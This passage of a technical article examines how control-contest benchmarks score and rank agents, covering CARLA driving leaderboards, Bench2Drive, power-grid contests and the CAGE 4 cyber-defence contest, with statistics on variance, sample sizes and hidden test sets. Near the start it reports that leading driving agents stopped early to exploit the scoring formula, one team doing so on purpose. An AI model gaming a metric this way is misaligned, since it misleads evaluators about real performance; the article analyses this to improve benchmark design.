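| Test town left out of training | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping multiplied the score by three to seven without improving the driving. The formula exaggerates this effect because it predicts less than 0.1 points for an agent that keeps going. Real infractions are unevenly spread, so a few lucky routes can raise the mean well above what a steady rate would give.

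The formula works better for stronger drivers. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with exact information about its surroundings, completed 92% of the validation routes with a penalty factor of 0.44, for a score of 40.2. Its penalty factor was about 0.93 per kilometre, just above the threshold of 0.922 for routes of that length, so it had nothing to gain from parking. The rule therefore distorted the behaviour of weak and mid-level agents, including every leading entry in 2024.

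The top agent on the official leaderboard at the time scored 6.9 and completed 18.1% of the route on average. No other leading agent got further. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, either on purpose or in effect. Low completion alone doesn't show intent, because an agent that drives badly also gets stuck, but the team behind the top entry acknowledged stopping early on purpose.

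### What Leaderboard 2.1 changed

CARLA's announcement of version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, says that early stopping went "against the spirit of the leaderboard". The routes and the traffic situations on them stayed the same. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty factor as 1 / (1 + the weighted number of infractions), with a weight of 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The old and new factors are nearly equal for one collision and far apart for many:

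| Vehicle collisions on a route | Old factor | New factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.07 |

If an agent would collect k weighted infractions over the whole route at a steady rate, its score after a fraction x of the route is now 100x / (1 + kx). This always rises with x, so stopping early no longer improves the score on average, but a weak agent gains little by continuing. With 20 vehicle collisions per route, k is 14, and the agent scores 4.2 points after a tenth of the route, 6.3 after half and 6.7 after all of it. The second half therefore adds only about 0.4 points.

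Stopping early can also still raise an agent's score when some stretches of the route are more dangerous than others and the agent can recognise them in advance. An agent that reaches the halfway point without an infraction has 50 points. If it then hits two pedestrians on the way to the finish, it ends with 33.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which divides the number of infractions by the distance driven before applying the penalties. Under this normalised score, the agent in the example would gain by finishing a 12 km route, because two collisions over that distance is a fairly low rate. In Zimmerlin's test, TF++ scored 5.02 when it kept driving and 0.98 when it stopped. But the normalised score is unsuitable for very short routes, because one collision in 150 metres counts as almost seven per kilometre, which would remove nearly the whole score.

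### Twelve kilometres or 150 metres

Bench2Drive, a benchmark that also runs in CARLA, avoids most of these problems by using short routes. Each of its 220 routes is about 150 metres long and has one dangerous situation, whereas the 20 validation routes average 12.39 km and have around 100 each. On a 150-metre route, the old rule would reward parking only if the penalty factor fell below 0.001 per kilometre, so its flaw hardly matters there.

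Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report results on both benchmarks for PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that, like PDM-Lite, gets exact positions instead of sensor data. A success on Bench2Drive means a perfect score on a route.

| Agent | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive successes | Long routes, normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 84.2 | 67.3% | 4.9 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 83.8% | 28.6 |
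| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 92.3% | 61.6 |

The ranking is the same, but TF++ looks on Bench2Drive like a good driver that needs minor improvements, and on the long routes it looks hopeless.

Most of the difference between the short-route and long-route scores comes from the same mistakes adding up over a longer distance. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.65 collisions per kilometre for TF++ on the long routes. If these were all collisions with vehicles and happened at a steady rate, the new formula would give about 90 points on a 150-metre route and between 6 and 7 on a 12.4 km route. The measured scores were 84.2 and 4.4.

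Zimmerlin and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They cut the long validation routes into short ones with a single situation each and kept 400 of them. Without training in that town, TF++ scored 85 on the short routes and, under the same older scoring formula, 1.08 on the uncut ones. The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the short routes were sampled to balance the types of situation and their scoring left out penalties for driving too slowly.

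The long routes separate strong agents better than Bench2Drive's short routes do. PlanT 2.0 and PDM-Lite are 33 points apart on the long routes but less than 5 apart on Bench2Drive. Weaker agents are easier to tell apart on Bench2Drive. Under the old formula without early stopping, TF++ and UniAD both scored below 1 on the long routes (0.96 and 0.23), but TF++ led by 84.2 to 45.8 on Bench2Drive. Short routes also give an agent a fresh start after each failure, so one blocked road doesn't hide how it performs in the next 50 situations.

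Short routes can't show whether mistakes build up over a long drive. Bench2Drive also tests agents in towns where they have trained, which can raise their scores substantially. PlanT 2.0's normalised score on the long routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when Gerstenecker and colleagues left the test town out of its training.

A planner's score can drop between short and long routes for reasons other than length. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, which uses the new formula, TF++ came first of eight planners on a set of short routes, with 90.2 points, and last on a set of routes of about 1.5 km, with 2.5. It completed only 4.6% of those longer routes, but on another set of about the same length it completed 89% and scored 55.3. Something other than distance must therefore have stopped it, perhaps the particular towns or a technical fault.

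### Mean, median or worst case

Once every scenario has a score, organisers still have to combine the scores. The same study gives results for 17 types of traffic situation, which make it possible to compare five rules on three of its planners:

| Rule | TF++ | PlanT 2.0 | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **55.9** | 53.0 | 42.8 |
| Median | 60.4 | **63.2** | 41.2 |
| Worst type | **12.4** | 5.9 | 7.3 |
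| Mean of the worst four types | **15.7** | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| Types with every route completed | 8 | **9** | 8 |

TF++ ranks first under three rules and PlanT 2.0 under two. CaRL is well behind on the mean but ranks above PlanT 2.0 under both rules based on the worst results.

The **mean** uses every result, so improving on any scenario raises it, even one the agent already handles well. How far good results make up for failures depends on the scoring scale. Under the 2020 power-grid rules, an immediate blackout cancelled out the points from more than one completed week, while under the 2019 rules it only added no points.

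Agents with similar mean scores can also do badly for different reasons, which need different fixes. Two other planners in the study, MTR+MPC and Diffusion-Planner, have mean scores of 30.4 and 29.8. MTR+MPC completes 69% of its routes, compared with 55% for Diffusion-Planner, but commits more infractions.

The **median** measures how well an agent does on a typical scenario, but not how badly it fails on others, so it is a poor choice for testing robustness. On the 2020 scale, an agent that completed 13 of the 24 weeks and caused an immediate blackout in the other 11 would have a median of 80 and a mean of −2.5. If two more weeks ended in immediate blackout, its median would drop to −100.

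The **worst case** rewards an agent only for improving its weakest result, which suits systems where one disaster is unacceptable. But it discards almost all of the information, and a single faulty scenario can decide the ranking. The **mean of the worst fraction**, such as the worst quarter, still concentrates on failures but doesn't depend on one scenario. In the 2020 robustness track, the worst quarter would have been six weeks, probably all ones the agent did not finish. The rule would therefore mostly have ranked agents by how long they survived, and would have been useless without partial credit for unfinished weeks.

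The two agents from the 2019 table show how sensitive these rules are. Scenario 2, where Smart Dispatcher did worse than nothing, is the most lopsided of the ten. Removing it changes Lebron James's lead as follows:

| Rule | Lead over ten scenarios | Lead without scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.5 | 21.6 |
| Median | 25.0 | 20.5 |
| Worst scenario | 57.5 | 27.5 |
| Mean of the worst three | 38.8 | 19.5 |

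The median moves least here because outliers have little effect on it, but in general it is noisier than the mean. If ten scores follow a bell curve, the median varies by chance about 20% more than the mean does, and the worst score varies almost twice as much as the mean. Scores in control contests tend to cluster at failure and completion instead, which makes the median unstable for any agent that completes about half of the scenarios.

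**Completion-first ranking** orders agents by the number of scenarios they complete and uses efficiency only to break ties. This makes explicit the ordering that the 2019 score produced in effect. With this rule, entrants in 2019 would still have put survival first, but they would have known that efficiency mattered in a tie.

The rule needs a strict definition of completion. MTR+MPC completed 90% of the distance on the study's four sets of full routes, but with a penalty factor of only 0.20, so counting finished routes would reward it despite its collisions and red-light violations. Bench2Drive's success rate avoids this by counting only perfect runs. The rule is also coarse, since one unlucky attack can make an agent fail a whole scenario and drop several places. Organisers could make it less coarse by breaking ties first on survival time and then on efficiency. For a contest meant to find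 robust agents, this rule seems the best of the five, as long as the scenarios are hard enough that not every agent completes them all.

No ranking rule can reliably separate agents whose scores differ by less than the chance variation between runs. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) ran each power-grid agent 20 times through all 52 of the 2022 contest's week-long test scenarios, with different random events each time. An agent's score, on the same scale as in 2020, typically varied by 3 to 4.5 points from one run to the next.

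The two best agents had mean scores of 44.43 and 43.84 over the 20 runs, but their median scores, 43.49 and 43.96, put them in the opposite order. If a contest ran each agent only once, the one with the lower mean would beat the other about 45% of the time.

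## How many scenarios are enough, and why the test set is hidden

The best result an agent can get is to complete every test scenario. But when there are only 10 or 24 scenarios, an agent that often fails on other scenarios can do this by luck.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the organisers draw n scenarios at random from the intended range, and an agent fails each one independently with probability p. Its chance of completing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out only the failure rates that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that remains possible is:

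p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Scenarios without a failure | 10 | 24 | 52 | 100 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest compatible failure rate | 26% | 12% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

If each scenario lasts a week, a failure rate of 12% means a blackout every eight or nine weeks on average, which no grid operator could accept. Even 299 weeks without a blackout are consistent with a rate of about one every two years.

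Clean records also become more common as more agents enter. Fifteen mediocre agents that each fail 15% of scenarios would on average produce about three clean records over ten scenarios. The 2019 power-grid contest also had three clean records, among roughly 15 very active participants. The winner was probably much better than these mediocre agents, since one version of it also completed 200 one-day scenarios, but its results on the ten test scenarios alone don't show that.

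Small differences in the number of failures also mean little. Two agents that each have a 10% chance of failing any scenario will have different numbers of failures after ten scenarios about 69% of the time, if their failures are independent. Organisers need about 430 scenarios per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent that completes 90% of scenarios and one that completes 95%.

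### Hand-picked and related scenarios

The calculation doesn't work if the organisers picked the scenarios by hand. In 2019 they looked for difficult days, so a record without failures may be stronger evidence than the same record on ordinary days, but nobody can say how much stronger because the ten scenarios are not a random sample.

Related scenarios provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 24 scenarios use only eight weather patterns, three scenarios for each, and an agent that survives one scenario always survives the other two with the same pattern. The 24 scenarios then amount to only eight independent tests, and surviving all of them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

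This can happen by accident. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined the software behind CAGE 4, a later contest in the same cyber-defence series as CAGE 2. The test program for one entry, KEEP, can run episodes in parallel, but each processor then keeps reusing the same scenario. A run of 100 episodes on 12 processors therefore contains at most 12 different scenarios, each repeated eight or nine times. In a pass-or-fail contest, passing all 12 scenarios would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%, compared with 3% for passing 100 different ones. Rice and colleagues know of no published score from this parallel mode.

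### Warm-up, feedback and one hidden run

Organisers keep the test set secret so that entrants can't overfit their agents to it. The 2020 power-grid contest, which Marot and colleagues describe, therefore had three phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, entrants tried out the submission system and reported problems. The organisers improved the simulator and adjusted the difficulty of the validation set, then fixed the test environment.
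2. In the feedback phase, entrants submitted agents and learned how long each one survived in every validation scenario.
3. In the test phase, the platform ran the agents on 24 new scenarios that the entrants had never seen.

The 2023 contest worked similarly. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), entrants had a little over two months of feedback, and the platform then ran each team's last successful submission once on a private test set.

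In both years, the organisers chose the validation and test scenarios by the same rules. If the test scenarios had been harder, most agents would have lost points, and it would have been hard to tell which ones had overfitted.

Allowing only one run matters because repeated attempts let a team get a higher score by luck. In the 2020 feedback phase, the 64 teams made more than 2,700 submissions, or about 42 each. If a team submits the same agent 40 times and its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, which was typical in Hassouna and colleagues' tests, its best score will on average be almost 9 points above the agent's true mean. This assumes each run has new random events. If the events are fixed, a team can get a similar effect by changing the agent slightly and keeping whichever version happens to do best.

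The best teams in 2020 kept their order from the feedback phase to the test phase in both tracks, with similar scores. The exception was UN-aiGridOperator, which lost about 10 points. In the robustness track, a loss of that size would have moved the second-placed team down to sixth.

UN-aiGridOperator won the open-submission stage of the feedback phase, where teams could win $200 or $400 for making their agents public. The stage used validation scores, so it rewarded teams for tuning agents to the validation scenarios. The leading teams held back their best agents.

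Marot and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, but bad luck could also explain it. If scores vary by 4 points from run to run, a given team would lose 10 points or more about 4% of the time, and at least one of 11 teams would do so about a third of the time. A team that leads a leaderboard is also more likely than others to have had good luck on it. In either case, the hidden test was useful because it showed that the team's validation score was a poor guide to how its agent would do on new scenarios.

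### Three sources of chance

An agent's score depends on chance in three ways:

- The organisers may happen to draw scenarios that suit it.
- Random events within a scenario, such as the timing of an attack, may help or hurt it.
- The agent may make random choices itself. Many learned agents give each action a probability and then draw one.

Let D be the variance between scenarios, E the variance from random events and A the variance from the agent's choices. If organisers run each of n scenarios r times, the variance of the agent's mean score is roughly:

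(D + (E + A) / r) / n

Adding new scenarios reduces all three sources of chance, while repeating the same ones reduces only the second and third, so for the same number of runs, new scenarios are at least as good as repeats. Repeats are useful when suitable scenarios are scarce, or when organisers want to measure how much of a score is luck.

Hassouna and colleagues' 20 runs through the 52 test weeks of the 2022 power-grid contest show the effect of random events. These are four of their agents:

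| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 3.89 | 35.62 to 40.78 |
| TopoAgent, corrected version | 41.81 | 3.11 | 40.33 to 44.00 |
| SoftGNN | 43.84 | 3.60 | 41.40 to 46.09 |
| SoftGNN with failure check | 44.43 | 3.27 | 42.33 to 47.34 |

The greedy expert simulates its possible actions and picks the best, so it always makes the same choice in the same situation. The standard deviation of 3.89 points in its score therefore comes from events in the simulator. If the weeks vary independently, the standard deviation is about 28 points for a single week and 5.7 for the mean over 24 weeks, as in the 2020 contest.

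SoftGNN is a neural network that was trained on the greedy expert's simulations. The version with the failure check also simulates the loss of single lines before it acts. This version beats the greedy expert by 6.5 points on average, but in a contest with one run, the greedy expert would score higher about 10% of the time.

Twenty runs are enough to establish that lead, but not to separate the top two agents, whose means differ by only 0.59 points with a standard error of 1.09. Confirming a difference that small would take about 260 runs of each agent. Hassouna and colleagues tested the best agent's lead over four of the others for statistical significance, but not its lead over the runner-up.

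### When the agent's own choices matter most

In CAGE 4, a team of five agents defends a company network against a scripted attacker for 500 steps. Each team's score was its mean over 100 episodes. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, while KEEP scored −193.68 and came fifth of 14.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios, changing only the random numbers it uses to choose its actions. Within a scenario, its score had a standard deviation of 59.4 points from run to run. The scenarios' underlying means had a standard deviation of only 21.0. The agent's own choices therefore accounted for this share of the variance between episodes:

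59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

The 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. The figure includes everything that follows from a choice, such as the attacker's response to it.

The contest's test program fixes the random numbers for the simulated network but not those for the agent, so a published score reflects one random run of the agent. With 100 episodes, KEEP's score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two complete runs of the same agent on the same scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points.

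The 95% interval for KEEP's mean was −202.6 to −180.1. For H-MARL Expert, a defender published after the contest, it was −140.6 to −122.1. Each interval is about 20 points wide, partly because four runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. The gap between the two defenders is still far too large to be luck.

The top two entries in the contest scored −113.81 and −118.46, a difference of 4.65 points. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time, so the gap would not show which entry is better. Confirming a gap of this size would take roughly 1,400 episodes per agent. Neither team released its agent, so outsiders can't run the extra episodes. The organisers of CAGE 2 had used 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length, and published confidence intervals.

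Making the agent deterministic isn't a good way to remove this variation. When KEEP always took the action it rated highest, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22 on the same scenarios.

Researchers who compare learning methods instead of finished agents also have to account for luck in training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a corrected version of its training program. The three agents scored −317, −219 and −190, although only the random numbers used in training differed.

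### Errors that more episodes can't fix

Rice and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring of CAGE 4. Actions in this contest take time, and restoring a computer to a clean state takes five steps. If an agent gets a new order before finishing the last one, the simulator discards the new order without an error message. The team still loses one point if the discarded order was to restore a computer. The reward tables in the contest's documentation don't list this penalty, and the standard observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy.

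KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the charge because their developers added a check for busy agents. Switching off the check had a large effect:

| Defender | With the check | Without the check | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes. It defended the network equally well but lost more than twice as many points. The charge also explains almost all of the difference for KEEP.

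Penalizing restorations that actually take place is reasonable, because they interrupt people's work. But it means the score partly measures how often a defender restores computers. KEEP's larger number of restorations accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points separating the two defenders in the table.

Running more episodes would only measure these effects more precisely. Correcting the scoring would make old scores no longer comparable with new ones. When users reported a related inconsistency in 2024, the maintainers said they would probably leave the code unchanged for that reason.

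A CAGE 4 score also depends on which attacker the agent faces. Rice and colleagues designed a harsher attacker called Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard one but takes full control of computers sooner, returns more often to those it already controls and spends more time disrupting services. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's to −842.76, about six times their usual losses.

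H-MARL Expert stayed ahead, so the ranking of these two didn't change, but their scores against the standard attacker didn't predict the collapse. Wrecker is designed to be destructive, and results against it don't show how often real attackers would behave this way. Scores also vary more against Wrecker. The standard error of KEEP's mean over 100 episodes rises from 6.3 to 32.4 points, so organisers who add a harsher attacker also need more episodes.

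### Why scores from different years don't match

Readers may want to know whether agents are improving from one contest to the next. These four results all come from power-grid simulations:

| Result | Lines in the grid | Scenario length | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 robustness track | 59 | One week | 59.26 points |
| Hassouna and colleagues' best agent, 2022 test weeks | 186 | One week | 44.43 points |
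| Zetto and colleagues' best agent | 20 | Four weeks | 98.43% of steps survived |
| Best agent on the small RL2Grid grid | 20 | One month | 99% of steps survived |

The first two results are on the same scale, but the lower score after 2020 doesn't necessarily mean that agents got worse. Completing a week is worth 80 points however hard the week is, and the 2022 contest used a larger grid with almost no fossil-fuel power. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) add that every L2RPN contest used different time series of demand and production, and they call comparisons between contests "far from trivial".

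Comparisons are even harder because each team chose which parts of the observation its agent would use and which actions the agent could take. A high score may therefore reflect a good list of actions more than a good learning method.

The RL2Grid benchmark standardises these choices. It has 39 tasks on seven versions of the simulated grids, with common observations, actions and rewards and month-long episodes. In 32 of the tasks, agents switch lines and substations, and the difficulty level sets how many actions they can choose from. On the 14-substation grid, they have 50 or 209 actions, while on the largest grids the number rises from 50 to about 73,000. In the other seven tasks, agents adjust the output of power plants.

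Standard tasks make it easier to see what causes an improvement. PPO, a common learning method, kept the 14-substation grid running for 74% of the month on average. Adding a rule to do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit raised this to 99%, even though the rule slowed training and left the agent with less practice. On a 118-substation grid with random line failures, the rule only raised PPO's result from 4% to 18%.

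Marchesini and colleagues couldn't test the contest entries because the entries used different observations and actions. The averages come from the end of training, whereas Zetto and colleagues tested their agents on scenarios they had held back. The 99% and 98.43% in the table are therefore not directly comparable, although both are for 14-substation grids.

*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) standardised tasks for several agents that share a grid, as control centres do. Each agent controls a fixed group of substations, with 11 groups on the largest grid. Episodes start at a random point in the time series and last four weeks on the two smaller grids and one week on the largest. Because the starting points are random, two research teams can draw different episodes from the same range of conditions and get different results by chance.

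Anyone can train on these public tasks, so they don't offer the protection of a hidden test set. A new secret test set every year does, but its scores can't be compared directly with last year's. Organisers can compare results across years by running the previous winner on the new scenarios or by reusing a few secret scenarios each year.

Researchers also often leave out information needed to compare results between papers. Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons of CAGE 4 agents, including the contest's leaderboard, for four details: the exact version of each agent, the sampling and spread of the scores, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None of the five included all four.

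Even a stated margin can mislead, because "±" can refer to different kinds of spread. For H-MARL Expert, it was ±44.60 in the developers' paper, which is the spread between single episodes. In a later paper it was ±0.87, which is the spread between the means of three runs of 500 episodes each.

### Remedies and what they cost

Pairing scenarios makes comparisons between agents more precise without extra computing time. Organisers run every agent on the same scenarios, with the same random events where possible, and compare the agents scenario by scenario, so no agent benefits from facing easier scenarios than a rival. Pairing helps most when scenarios differ greatly in difficulty and agents find the same ones hard. It helps little in CAGE 4 because most of the variation comes from the agents. For two agents like KEEP, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference over 100 episodes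 from 8.9 points to 8.4.

Pairing didn't help with the rescaled 2019 scores either. Lebron James led Smart Dispatcher by 29.5 points on average, but even if the ten scenarios are treated as a random sample, the paired 95% interval for that lead is wide, from about 7 to 52. The two agents did well on different scenarios, so there was no shared pattern of difficulty for pairing to remove.

Repeated runs with different seeds (the starting values for the random numbers) take less computing time than it may seem. In 2020, the platform allowed each submission 30 minutes, so the more than 2,700 submissions in the feedback phase could have taken about 1,350 hours. Running the ten best agents in each track 20 times on the test set would have taken at most 200 hours. For KEEP, running the same 100 scenarios four times would reduce the standard error from 6.3 points to 3.6, while running 400 different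 scenarios once would reduce it to 3.2.

Publishing confidence intervals takes almost no extra work but may leave a contest without a clear winner. In the 2020 adaptability track, second and third place were 0.06 points apart, a gap that a difference of less than 1.5 points in just one of the 24 weeks would explain. An agent could gain that much by surviving roughly three hours longer in a week it didn't finish. Organisers can announce in advance that they will run extra scenarios for agents whose scores are too close to separate, and split the prize if the scores are still too close.

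New test sets take a lot of work because someone has to build the scenarios and check that they are solvable. They also don't stay new for long. After the 2023 power-grid contest, CodaLab opened a "legacy phase" in which latecomers could test their agents in the same environment. This is a good way to compare new agents with old ones, but the more often people use it, the more their agents will fit those particular scenarios.

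Results for each scenario let readers check whether one lucky week decided the ranking, and can also expose faults in the test. The test program for CAGE 4 recorded the actions agents carried out and each episode's total score, but not the reward at each step, which made the penalty for discarded orders hard to notice. Detailed results take up little storage, but publishing them reveals information about the scenarios, so organisers have to wait until the final ranking and leave out any scenarios they want to reuse.
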